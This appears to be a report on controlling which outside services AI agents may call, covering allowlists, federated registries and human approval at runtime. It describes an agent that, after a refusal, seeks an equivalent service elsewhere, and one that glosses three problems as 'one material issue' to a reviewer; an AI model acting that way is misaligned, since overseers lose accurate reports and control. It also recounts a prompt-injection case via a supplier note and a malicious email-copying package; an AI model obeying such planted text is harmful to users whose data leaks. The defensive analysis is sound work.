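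In September 2025, somebody published the package postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. The security company Koi found that the first 15 versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every email to an outside address. Postmark said that the package had impersonated it and that it had not published an MCP server on npm.

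Koi presents the package as a tool that developers had come to trust, but they had little time to do so. Snyk, another security company, dates the first version to 15 September and the last to 17 September, and says the package was gone from npm by 25 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) also dates the malicious version to 17 September. The harmless versions were the newest for only about two days, and the malicious ones for up to eight.

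This short history limits what version pinning could have done:

| Control | Effect on the secret copies |
|---|---|
| Pinning version 1.0.15 or earlier | Would have prevented them |
| Pinning version 1.0.16 or later | Would have kept the malicious code in place |
| Asking Postmark whether the package was its own | Would have exposed the impersonation before installation |
| Reading the code of each new version | Could have revealed the added line |
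| Limiting the recipients that the agent may enter | Would have missed them, because the package added the extra recipient after the agent's call |
| Comparing the tool's responses with earlier ones | Would probably have missed them, because the tool could still report that it had sent the email |

A pin preserves whatever the operator approved, good or bad. In this case, the legal entity field would have protected more operators than the version field if someone had checked the name with Postmark instead of just copying it from the package.

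Koi also notes that removing the package from npm did not remove the copies already installed. An operator therefore needs to be able to withdraw an entry from its gateway immediately and find every machine that still runs the software.

### Stale and padded lists

A list can also become less useful as services disappear. Liu and colleagues tested remote MCP servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 per cent. Commercial suppliers under contract should be more dependable than servers on an open platform, but on any list, entries that no longer work lower $p$ and interrupt more tasks.

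Employees who are tired of refusals will ask for a longer list. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a single set of permissions wide enough for every task will often exceed what any one task needs. The survey of authorisation methods observes that developers are tempted to give agents a broad range of tools at the start, because agents are valuable for their flexibility.

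If staff add services without assessing them, $p$ rises and the agent finishes more tasks, but the additions do not count as approvals. A processor without a contract remains unlawful to use even if its address is on the list. The gateway can prevent the worst cases by rejecting any entry whose legal entity or contract field is empty. It can also flag entries that no agent has used for months. Removing them should disrupt little, since Liu and colleagues found that removing redundant tools had a negligible effect on agents' existing work.

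### Catalogues, categories and expiry dates

Some companies already combine an allowlist with search in a private catalogue, as Uber does for its internal tools. Filling a large catalogue is expensive, which is one reason for organisations to share the vetting.

The operator can also draw up a shorter list for each task from the full catalogue. This limits the damage if somebody manipulates the agent, but it causes more refusals. Noyan tested software that read a description of each task and predicted the permissions it would need. Depending on the model, the software withheld at least one required permission in 11 to 21 per cent of tasks. The test used 100 tasks from an invented company, so real rates could differ considerably.

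An operator can also approve a category of service instead of individual companies. For example, an entry might permit any source of published salary statistics that receives no personal data and passes sanctions screening. Such an entry cannot replace a processor contract or a licence that names the recipient. It also gives the operator fewer known companies to monitor, because the operator may not know which ones its agent will use next.

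Expiry dates force somebody to look at an entry again. A short expiry period for every entry would waste effort, since Bharti found that most registry entries do not change from one month to the next. Rechecking only the services that changed most in the past also works poorly. When limited to 5 per cent of servers, this method caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed.

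Bharti recommends rechecking an entry as soon as the fingerprint of its description changes, and checking the whole catalogue periodically. These findings concern short public descriptions, and a company can change its owner or sub-contractor without changing its description. An entry should therefore also expire when the legal basis for using the service lapses, whether that is a contract, security certificate, export licence or adequacy decision.

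## Federated registries that vouch for services

With an allowlist, each operator has to vet every service itself, even if others have already vetted it. A federated registry divides this work among several organisations, which run a directory jointly and each vouch for their own entries under shared rules. An operator examines the registry's members and rules once, and its agent can then use a listed service that nobody at the operator has heard of.

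The operator is in effect agreeing to accept other people's approvals. Whether that satisfies the law depends on what the registry checked before listing a company and what the company promised when it joined.

### From admission to revocation

Suppose a group of employers and staffing agencies sets up a registry of recruitment services, and the Swiss salary company applies through a member in Zurich.

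1. Admission. The member establishes which legal entity is applying, examines its security and has it sign the registry's terms.
2. Signed entry. The member publishes the company's details, the service's address and an expiry date. It signs the entry with a cryptographic key, so that any later alteration shows.
3. Lookup. The agent in Paris asks the registry for a source of Swiss salaries and receives the entry.
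4. Verification. The employer's gateway checks the signature, the signer's membership and the expiry date. It also checks that the service holds the key named in the entry.
5. Revocation. If the company breaks the rules or changes hands, the member withdraws the entry, and gateways refuse the next call.

People take days or weeks to handle admission, but software can do most of the remaining work. In *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), a registry confirms that an applicant controls its domain, issues certificates and records the applicant's key in a public log. When an agent searches, the software drops any candidate whose entry has expired or whose registry has lost its trusted status.

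*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a federation of eight organisations. Each one issues certificates to its own agents, and a request passes only if one of the eight signed the agent's certificate. Organisations vet agents only when they issue certificates, so the check during a request shows only that one of them vetted the agent earlier. The simulation tests revocation only for a whole partner organisation. A recruitment registry would also need to remove one bad service without cutting off the other companies that the same member had admitted.

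Registries built by different groups cannot yet exchange entries easily. Jimenez and colleagues found no standard for this, because each group has its own way of naming agents, passing on updates and establishing trust.

### What an entry proves

An entry in the MCP Registry proves only that its publisher controls a GitHub account or web domain. The registry leaves security scanning to the libraries that host the software and to the marketplaces that reuse its listings. Under its *moderation policy*, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam but do not remove servers for having security vulnerabilities.

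The maintainers chose this openness and expect other registries to add stricter checks. Curation seems to make some difference. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that randomly drawn servers omitted safety annotations, which are labels describing a tool's risks, 17.3 percentage points more often than curated ones. But curators cannot rely on scanners alone, because in a study the paper cites, manual checks confirmed fewer than half of a sample of security alerts.

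*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a federation in which each organisation runs its own registry and all the registries share an index of what services can do. A record's address is a fingerprint of its contents, so an agent can detect any change. Publishers can choose to sign their records using Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to a login, such as an employee's company account, and records the signature in a public log.

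An auditor can attach its own signed evaluation to a record. None of the other three designs compared here has a built-in way to share an assessment. Each operator decides which signers to accept and how many to require. Muscariello and colleagues leave common rules for trust between organisations to future work. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) notes a common criticism that a system relying only on Sigstore has a partly centralised root of trust.

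*Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol (ARDP)* (Pioli, 2026) proposes a stricter federation. Each agent's identifier names the authority responsible for the agent. The agent has to prove with a signature that it controls the identifier, and has to renew its registry entry before the entry expires. Registries share entries only if they have explicitly agreed to trust each other, and a partner registry signs its answers. An operator can therefore see who vouched for a service, but each authority decides how to vet applicants. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, has no formal standing at the IETF, and was due to expire in August 2026.

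GLEIF's system starts with the organisation, which has a code called a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) and proves its identity with a digital credential called a verifiable LEI (vLEI). Griffin and colleagues propose extending this system to agents. The organisation's credential supports a credential for a named officer, who issues the agent a mandate with permitted actions, limits and an end date. In their example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currency up to a set amount. The payment provider checks the whole chain from organisation to agent, and whether anyone has revoked the mandate, before it carries out the transaction.

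This mandate still lacks a final data format and a standard way for payment providers to check it. If services used it too, an operator could learn which company runs a service and who authorised its agent to accept terms. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar check in which the source of trust is the state or an authority it designates. Agents would transact through a new kind of legal entity, and a national register would record each entity's owners and cryptographic keys.

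The four existing designs meet few of the law's demands:

| What the law may require | MCP Registry | AGNTCY directory | ARDP | vLEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A GitHub account or domain | The signer's login, if there is a signature | An identifier and the authority behind it | The legal entity and the officer acting for it |
| Assessment of the service | None to rely on | Optional evaluations by others | Left to each authority | None |
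| Contract with the operator | None | None | None | None, but shows who may sign |
| Country of processing | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified | Company addresses only |
| Sub-contractors | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified |

Extra registry fields for a service's country and sub-contractors would help only if a federation member checked the answers. A legal entity identifier (LEI) also does not replace ownership screening, because its data on parent companies are based on which company consolidates the entity's accounts and can miss a blocked individual who owns half the shares.

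### Common terms for members

A registry can supply the missing contract by requiring every member to sign the same terms when it joins. The terms have to give members rights against each other, because a promise made only to the registry may not help an employer whose data a service has leaked. The employer has to join as well. For transfers abroad, the terms could use the docking clause in the SCCs.

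A processor contract also has to describe the work. The registry could define standard jobs, such as "analyse a CV for one vacancy and delete it within 30 days", and each service would accept the jobs it can do. The employer's gateway would then refuse any call that did not fit one of them.

Common terms could even solve the problem of notifying clients about new sub-processors. If the registry announced each new company 30 days before any agent could send it clients' data, a recruitment agency could pass the announcement on, and its clients would have a month to object, even though the agent's later call to the company takes only a second. This would work for a registry with a few dozen services, but with thousands, clients would receive notices about companies that the agency's agent might never use, and a regulator might doubt that the clients had a real chance to object.

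Other laws require more than a signed contract. The maker of a recruitment agent would have to join the registry too, to get the agreement that the AI Act requires, and would still have to check how a new psychometric test affects its agent's rankings. A bank could take the terms that DORA requires from the common contract, but it would have to do its own due diligence and update its own register. A company that needs an export licence would still have to get it separately, because a registry cannot issue one.

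### What dataspaces can enforce

European dataspaces, which are networks in which companies share data under common rules, already combine membership with contracts. In Catena-X, which serves the car industry, companies accept common terms for data exchange when they join, and their software can present a credential to prove that they have accepted them. Two members then agree on conditions for particular data, and a program called a connector enforces the agreement.

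Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, used test software from the Catena-X project to test what happens when an AI agent is on the receiving side of a contract. In twelve negotiations, the receiving side tried tactics such as inventing an offer or asking for wider permission, and none led to an agreement broader than the terms the provider had stored. One request that quoted an old offer did receive newer, wider terms, so an operator should record the version it finally agreed to.

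The connector decides whether data may move, but it does not change what the data contain. Lee and Lee used a certificate of origin, a trade document that names the exporter and the buyer. The agreement required the removal of these names before a language model saw the document. They compared three ways of carrying this out in 105 cases:

| Method | Cases in which a protected name reached the model |
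|---|---|
| Instruction in the model's prompt | 105 |
| Filter on which tools the agent can see | 105 |
| Gateway that removes the named fields | 0 |

In further tests with nine model configurations, the gateway again let nothing through and did not reduce success on harmless tasks. Without it, the names reached the model even when the agent was doing legitimate work and was not under attack. But the gateway failed in all seven measurable cases where the name was outside its own field, for example in free text. A CV is mostly free text, so a recruitment registry could not rely on this method to remove a candidate's identity.

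The test concerns data that an agent receives, while an operator searching for services is more worried about data that its agent sends. The same limit applies to sent data, because once a service has the CV, the connector cannot control what the service does with it. Lee and Lee point out that the process handling the data may be several delegations away from the organisation that signed. The standard language for dataspace policies has no term that limits such delegation. Lee and Lee propose a limit but have not tested it, and it would not stop an agent from pasting data it lawfully holds into a message to another agent.

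They also warn against letting agents publish the rules that bind them. In their model, the duty to remove names applied to every field classed as an identity. Moving the buyer's name into the class of public trade facts ended its protection without changing the policy text. All six edits of this kind changed what the agent could obtain, and a checker that read only the policy text missed them all. In a federated registry, one such change to a shared definition could affect every member, so a person should approve it.

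### Proof that the caller accepted the terms

Under Anumati, Kadaboina's April 2026 proposal for recording consent, the agent accepts a service's terms on first contact. The service publishes its terms as a list of permissions, prohibitions and obligations, with a version number and a digital fingerprint. The agent must state whether it understands and accepts each clause. The service checks that this record is complete and matches the current version of the terms before it takes any calls. If the agent disputes a clause, the service can block only the functions that the clause governs.

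The agent has to check the relevant clause before each action. It also has to accept the terms again when the service changes them, or when the operator changes the agent's model, tools or instructions.

Kadaboina tested the design with a model checker, a speed test and a demonstration. The model checker explored every possible sequence of events within limits that allowed three changes of terms and two changes to the agent. It found no sequence in which an agent used a service without a valid acceptance. In the speed test, a laptop checked a chain of 20 acceptances in under 0.4 milliseconds, not counting network time or signature verification, which the software did not yet support. In the demonstration, which used two agents, the caller's own check blocked a request to profile customers' behaviour and allowed a statistical analysis of the same data.

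These results show that the rules are consistent and take few resources to run, but not that an agent will do what it agreed to, because the agent itself reports what it has understood and which model it runs. A language model may also interpret the same clause differently on two occasions. Kadaboina expects the first uses to be in closed company settings, where the parties already trust each other, and leaves defences against hostile agents to later work.

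The record also leaves a gap in data protection. It mainly proves that the caller accepted the service's terms, while Article 28 of the GDPR requires the service to follow the controller's instructions. A registry could close this gap by requiring services to include their own duties in their published terms. By accepting those terms, the agent would complete a contract that the registry's lawyers had already read.

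### Three precedents

Web browsers have relied on third parties to vouch for unfamiliar websites since the 1990s. A certificate authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a web domain, and the browser accepts any site with a certificate from an authority on its list. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used a false Google certificate to intercept the connections of about 300,000 users, most of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but didn't tell the public until after the Google certificate was exposed at the end of August.

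Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The users whose messages had been exposed were harmed most, though they had never chosen DigiNotar or heard of it. Dutch public bodies also had to replace their certificates in a hurry. Since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, where a domain's owner can spot a false one, though the logs do not stop an authority from issuing it.

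Another weakness appeared in 2017, when the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. He obtained a stricter kind of certificate, for which the authority checks the legal entity, and some browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the well-known payment company's. The authority had verified a real company, but users could not tell from the name which one it was. A unique code such as the LEI would help software distinguish such companies, if the operator knows which code to expect.

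The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, like Safe Harbor before it, relies on companies to certify themselves. The US Department of Commerce runs the list of these companies, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks its promises. Under Safe Harbor, some companies also paid private firms to check them. One of these firms, TRUSTe, told the public that it rechecked its clients every year, but the FTC found that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case in 2014.

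When the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, companies that had relied on it needed another legal basis for sending personal data to the US. In 2016, Hamburg's data protection authority fined Adobe, Unilever and the drinks maker Punica a total of €28,000 because they had not switched in time. The fines fell on the companies sending the data, not on the US Department of Commerce, which ran the list of certified companies.

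EU trusted lists give an operator the most legal certainty. Each member state publishes a signed list of the companies that may provide "qualified" electronic signatures and similar services. A company gains this status only after an audit, a public supervisor's decision, and its appearance on the list. It must pass a new audit at least every two years. If its service causes damage, the law presumes that the company acted intentionally or negligently unless it proves otherwise.

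Supervision of this kind can still fail. DigiNotar had also issued qualified certificates under earlier EU rules, and the Dutch regulator ended its registration only in September 2011, about two months after the break-in. A supervisor can act only on problems it knows about, and DigiNotar had not disclosed the break-in. Trust service providers in the EU must now report serious security incidents within 24 hours.

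### Regulators and liability

No data protection authority, bank supervisor or export agency has to accept a registry's vetting in place of the operator's own. Trusted lists get their legal force from a regulation, and no such regulation covers salary tools or psychometric tests.

A registry can still supply good evidence where the law requires the operator's judgement, much like codes and certificates under the GDPR or consortium checks under the proposed US banking guidance. An operator that examined the registry's methods and tested a sample of its entries would be in a stronger position than one that just trusted the list.

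Liability is also unsettled. If the Zurich member admits a fraudulent salary company, an injured employer might sue the company, the member or the registry. The company may have vanished, and the member and the registry may say they only confirmed its identity. Griffin and colleagues say it is an open question who bears the remaining risk when a check relied on out-of-date information. They also want a record of who verified what in each check, and under which conditions, so the parties can settle disputes later.

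Members could partly address this in their contract by making whoever admits a company liable for careless checks, up to a fixed limit, and by requiring insurance. This would give members a reason to check properly, but it would raise fees, and an employer could still face a regulator's fine above that limit. It would also do little for a candidate whose data have leaked, unless the contract gave candidates rights too.

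### Entries that go stale

Public listings go out of date quickly. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that only 76 of 179 addresses from two registries accepted a connection. *Exposed by Design* reports that 193 of 464 working servers were unreachable about three days later. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) examined 1,000 registry entries and found that the number of unreachable ones rose from 40 in October 2026 to 119 in November.

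An active service that has lost its approval is more dangerous than a dead address, which only wastes a call. So is a service that returns under its old name with different contents. Bharti found that 885 servers vanished from the MCP Registry at least once in 89 days, but only 133 were missing at the end. The great majority of those that returned were unchanged, and version pinning would catch the rest.

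Revocation takes effect only when gateways learn of it. To save time, a gateway may store a service's status for $T$ seconds. If the agent makes $r$ calls a second, the number of calls that can get through after revocation is about

$$N = rT$$

Lee and Lee counted 99 calls that got through after a revocation when the cache lasted five seconds and 591 when it lasted thirty, or about 20 a second. ARDP's sample settings keep entries for 300 seconds by default, which would allow about 6,000 such calls at that rate. When the gateway checked before every call, none got through, and the check added only 20 milliseconds to each call. A version that looked up the agreement but not the separate list of revocations refused no calls during the thirty-second test.

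For personal data, 20 milliseconds is a short enough delay that the gateway should check every time. Storing the status would save little time in open discovery because, as Griffin and colleagues observe, most encounters there are first encounters. But fast revocation cannot help until somebody notices the problem. An entry that renews itself every five minutes shows that the service is online, but not whether its owner or sub-contractors have changed since last year, so the member that admitted the company still has to repeat its original checks from time to time.

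### Small suppliers

Audits, insurance and legal fees could keep small companies out of a registry, along with many of the specialised services that make dynamic discovery useful. Muscariello and colleagues made signatures optional partly so that casual publishers wouldn't have to manage keys. The registry's staff can also become a bottleneck. Lee and Lee estimate that a dataspace with a central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participants just to approve changes to policies and data classifications. Letting participants review their own changes would reduce the central team's work by an amount that depends on how often they alter shared definitions.

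A registry can base its requirements on the data a service receives. A salary tool that receives only a job title and a city might need just an identity check and sanctions screening, while a company that scores psychometric tests should undergo a full assessment. For a small supplier that already sells to large companies, one assessment that hundreds of operators accept would be cheaper than hundreds of separate questionnaires.

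Members may also want to keep out their competitors. EU competition law limits this. A registry can reduce the risk further by publishing its criteria, explaining refusals and letting someone other than a rival hear appeals. Even the MCP Registry, which admits almost anyone, lets publishers contest a removal.

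## Asking a human during the task

Allowlists and registries don't help when an agent needs a service that nobody has vetted. The operator can either have its gateway refuse the call or use runtime escalation, which means pausing the agent so that a person can decide whether to allow the call.

### From trigger to decision

Suppose the recruitment agent in Paris wants to send a CV to the skills platform in Singapore, which is not on the employer's allowlist. An escalation has five steps:

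1. A rule in the gateway matches the call, in this case because the platform is unknown.
2. The gateway holds the call. The CV stays in Paris, and the agent waits or works on another part of the task.
3. A reviewer sees which company would receive the data, exactly what would leave and why the agent wants to send it.
4. The reviewer approves the call, refuses it or changes it, for example by replacing the CV with a short list of skills.
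5. The gateway logs the request, the evidence on the screen, the reviewer's name and the decision. If the reviewer approved, it sends exactly what the reviewer saw.

If nobody answers, the gateway should keep holding the call, because otherwise a busy reviewer would approve things by doing nothing.

The third step is the hardest. The gateway has the service's address and the data, but often doesn't have the names of the company and its owners or the country of processing, so the reviewer may have to look these up. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for that research. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance case in which the agent summarises three separate problems as "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the policy based on that summary.

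The effect of a call can also depend on earlier steps. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a person shown only the next action would have no reason to refuse. The paper's approval screen therefore also quotes the user's original restriction, states where the file's contents came from and links to the evidence.

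*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the reviewer refuses the Singapore platform, the agent may find a similar one in Malaysia. The refusal should therefore cover sending this CV for this purpose, not just one web address.

### Triggers and reviewers

AEPD advises controllers to decide at the design stage which actions need human approval. Its examples include high-impact decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, unusual behaviour, and purchases above the user's set limit. Sending a CV to a stranger is also irreversible, since the operator cannot make the recipient forget it.

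| Trigger | Main weakness | Suitable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| New party | Also stops harmless lookups | A purchasing manager, once somebody has identified the company |
| Sensitive data | Misses data that nobody has labelled correctly | A data protection specialist |
| New country | Depends on knowing where the service processes data | A lawyer |
| Spending limit | Misses cheap calls that reveal a lot | The user up to a set amount, then a manager |

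An operator will usually need to combine these triggers. A rule about new countries should treat an unknown country as a new one. The agent doesn't need to escalate harmless lookups that the allowlist already permits by category.

The recruiter who started the task knows best whether the task needs the CV, but probably can't judge Singapore's surveillance laws or sign a contract for the employer. In Bhadane and colleagues' example, the software let the junior underwriter approve the policy, although the $8.2 million at risk required a senior colleague's approval. The gateway should therefore check both that a person can access the approval screen and that they have the authority to make the particular decision.

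AEPD considers supervision effective only if the reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, suitable training, independence from pressure, the relevant information at the right moment, and enough time for each decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the EU AI Act similarly requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them.

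### What an approval achieves in law

A reviewer can always refuse a call, but their approval is enough only where the law leaves the decision to the operator. They cannot agree to a contract on the other company's behalf or grant a government licence.

| Request | What the reviewer can decide | What the approval cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Buy salary figures without sending personal data | Whether to spend the money | The contract and checks that DORA requires, if the operator is a bank and the rules apply |
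| Send a CV to a new processor in France | Whether the task needs the CV | A processor contract |
| Send a CV to a new processor in Singapore | Whether the task needs the CV | Signed standard contractual clauses and a transfer assessment |
| Rank candidates with a new psychometric test | Whether to ignore the result | The supplier agreement and evidence that the agent still ranks candidates fairly |
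| Upload the turbine blade design to Seoul | Whether to stop the upload | An export licence |

The operator can use the pause to do the missing legal work. A lawyer might assess the Singapore platform and sign the clauses with it, which could take weeks, and the agent could then send the CV. The transfer would be lawful because of the assessment and the signed clauses, not because a person approved it. Approving the call without that work could weaken the operator's position. If an employee in Ohio approves the upload to Seoul without a licence, the log may be evidence that the company knew where the controlled file was going.

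### Article 14 and the supervisor's responsibility

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. These duties start in December 2027 for recruitment agents.

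Article 14 doesn't mention approving suppliers, and people disagree about whether it requires a decision on every action. In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, Henri Sirkkavaara argues that oversight of agents has to produce evidence for each consequential action. His example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each permission looks acceptable alone, but using all three in sequence could amount to theft. Remy Wehrung replies that the operator should first justify giving the agent those permissions together, and that constant escalation would become permanent prior authorisation.

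Sirkkavaara, who promotes his own software for this purpose, answers that software can score every action and send only the riskiest to a person. The word "commensurate" fits that reading better than one that requires people to approve everything.

AEPD warns organisations against using human supervision to shift responsibility, for example by blaming the supervisor for a failure that began with the design of the system. It accepts that supervisors should have clearly assigned responsibility within limits, but their role does not replace the controller's duty of care. An employer that lets its agent search the whole internet therefore can't defend an unlawful transfer by pointing out that a recruiter approved it.

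### The daily workload

Suppose an operator's agents carry out $N$ tasks a day with $k$ outside calls each, and a share $u$ of the calls go to unknown parties. If each review takes $t$ minutes, the reviewers need

$$H = \frac{N \times k \times u \times t}{60}$$

hours a day. With 1,000 tasks, four calls each and 5 per cent to unknown parties, there are 200 escalations. At 10 minutes each, they take about 33 hours, or the full day of at least four people. If each needs a two-hour legal review, they take 400 hours, which would occupy 50 lawyers working eight hours a day. Even two hours is much less than a full vendor review usually takes.

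About 19 per cent of tasks pause at least once if the unknown parties are spread randomly across the calls, by the same calculation as for allowlists. The length of the delay also depends on the queue, and a request that arrives in the evening may wait until morning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for agents with long tasks.

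The operator can reduce the load by reusing approvals. Suppose the 200 calls go to 40 different services, and one decision covers all of a service's calls. Suppose also that after a few months most services are familiar, and only ten new ones appear each day:

| Situation | Decisions a day | At 10 minutes each | At 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision for every call | 200 | 33 hours | 400 hours |
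| One decision for each of 40 services | 40 | 7 hours | 80 hours |
| Ten new services a day | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 hours |

Reusing an approval doesn't reduce the number of requests to the human if every call goes to a different company. A reused approval also becomes an allowlist entry, so it needs the same limits on data, purpose, country and duration. A recruiter's approval to send one job title to a salary company should not later let the agent send that company a CV.

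People often make reusable permissions too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of the coding agent's active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands, and that many of these rules let the agent run almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired or in a hurry.

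Others leave most decisions for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 35 people to set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules.

### How well people review requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

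Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative, which gives it an interest in the result. Even so, a reviewer with 200 requests a day would pass 50 prompts well before the end of a shift.

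Better information helps. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and compared four approval screens with 20 people each:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
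| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it may have helped further, but the study was small and the adjusted difference could be zero. The best screen also did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

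At 33 seconds each, 200 reviews would take less than two hours. But these reviewers already had the relevant facts and did not need to find out who owned an unfamiliar company. If two of the 200 requests were unsafe and the rates for the best screen still applied, the reviewers would approve an unsafe request about every two days and refuse about 28 legitimate ones a day. Real rates could be quite different, since people who rarely see an unsafe request may stop looking for one.

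Yan had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated agent on everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of those seven and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. People who set their own rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points fewer. Most of the unwanted actions that went ahead in that group did so because participants approved them when asked, not because a rule allowed them automatically.

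Experience with agents can also change how people review the agents' work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, and their comments per review fell by 22 per cent. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. The agents' code may have improved, so the study does not prove that the reviewers became careless. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

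People may accept a machine's mistake because correcting it takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen with a single button for "yes" and a long form for "no" would encourage the same behaviour.

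Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. A prompt that names a web domain but not the company behind it also leaves the effects of approval unclear.

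### Approvals that go out of date

A reviewer can make a sound decision that is wrong by the time the agent acts on it. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 by itself. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The claim now needs a senior employee's approval, but a system that checks only whether an approval exists would still pay it.

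Approval to use a newly found service can become outdated before the agent acts on it. For example, a lawyer might approve sending a CV to a platform in Switzerland on Monday. By Tuesday, the platform may have moved its processing to another country, or the agent may have added a medical certificate to the file. The longer the agent waits in a queue or works on other steps, the more time there is for such changes.

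Bhadane and colleagues propose storing each approval together with the facts, rules and authority behind it. If any of these changes, the approval lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the change is later reversed. The software checks again immediately before the action, and no new information may enter between that check and the action. An approval for the Swiss platform would therefore depend on the platform's owner, terms and place of processing, and on the exact contents of the file.

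They tested the design on 42 scripted cases and compared it with a system that never rechecked an approval:

| Result | No recheck | Approval tied to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, out of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Actions that took effect although the final facts called for stopping them, out of 23 | 15 (65.2%) | 1 (4.3%) |
| Proposed actions sent to a person, out of 43 | 5 (11.6%) | 14 (32.6%) |

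The design stopped 14 of the 15 outdated approvals before the action. In the other case, the facts changed after the software had sent the instruction but before it took effect, so the system had to compensate for the result afterwards, which would be difficult with a CV.

The comparison favours the new design, because Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases and compared it with a system that could not recheck anything. They acknowledge that a system that applied its current rules just before each action could catch many of the same changes. In the test, the new design needed more human attention, sending almost three times as many actions to a person. It also relies on someone to report changes that a gateway cannot detect, such as a new owner.

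The number of repeat reviews depends on which facts are treated as relevant. In a separate test with five cases and many irrelevant events, treating every change as important led to 74 rechecks and five needless cancellations. Tracking only the facts behind each approval led to none. But if the operator fails to list a relevant fact for tracking, an outdated approval will stay in force.

### Batching, sampling and a second model

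Batching means putting several requests to a reviewer together. People may take a larger decision more seriously. For example, Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied the timing of checks in *When Should Users Check?*, in which 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Checking at selected points during the task reduced the total time by 13.54 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it.

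An agent cannot list a company in its plan before finding it. If approvals are batched, the agent must either hold each new call until the next batch, which delays the task, or send the data before a human reviews the call. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study could correct a mistake and have the agent redo the work, but a reviewer cannot retrieve a CV once the agent has sent it to an unfamiliar company. Batching therefore suits tasks in which the agent can find all the services it needs before sending them anything.

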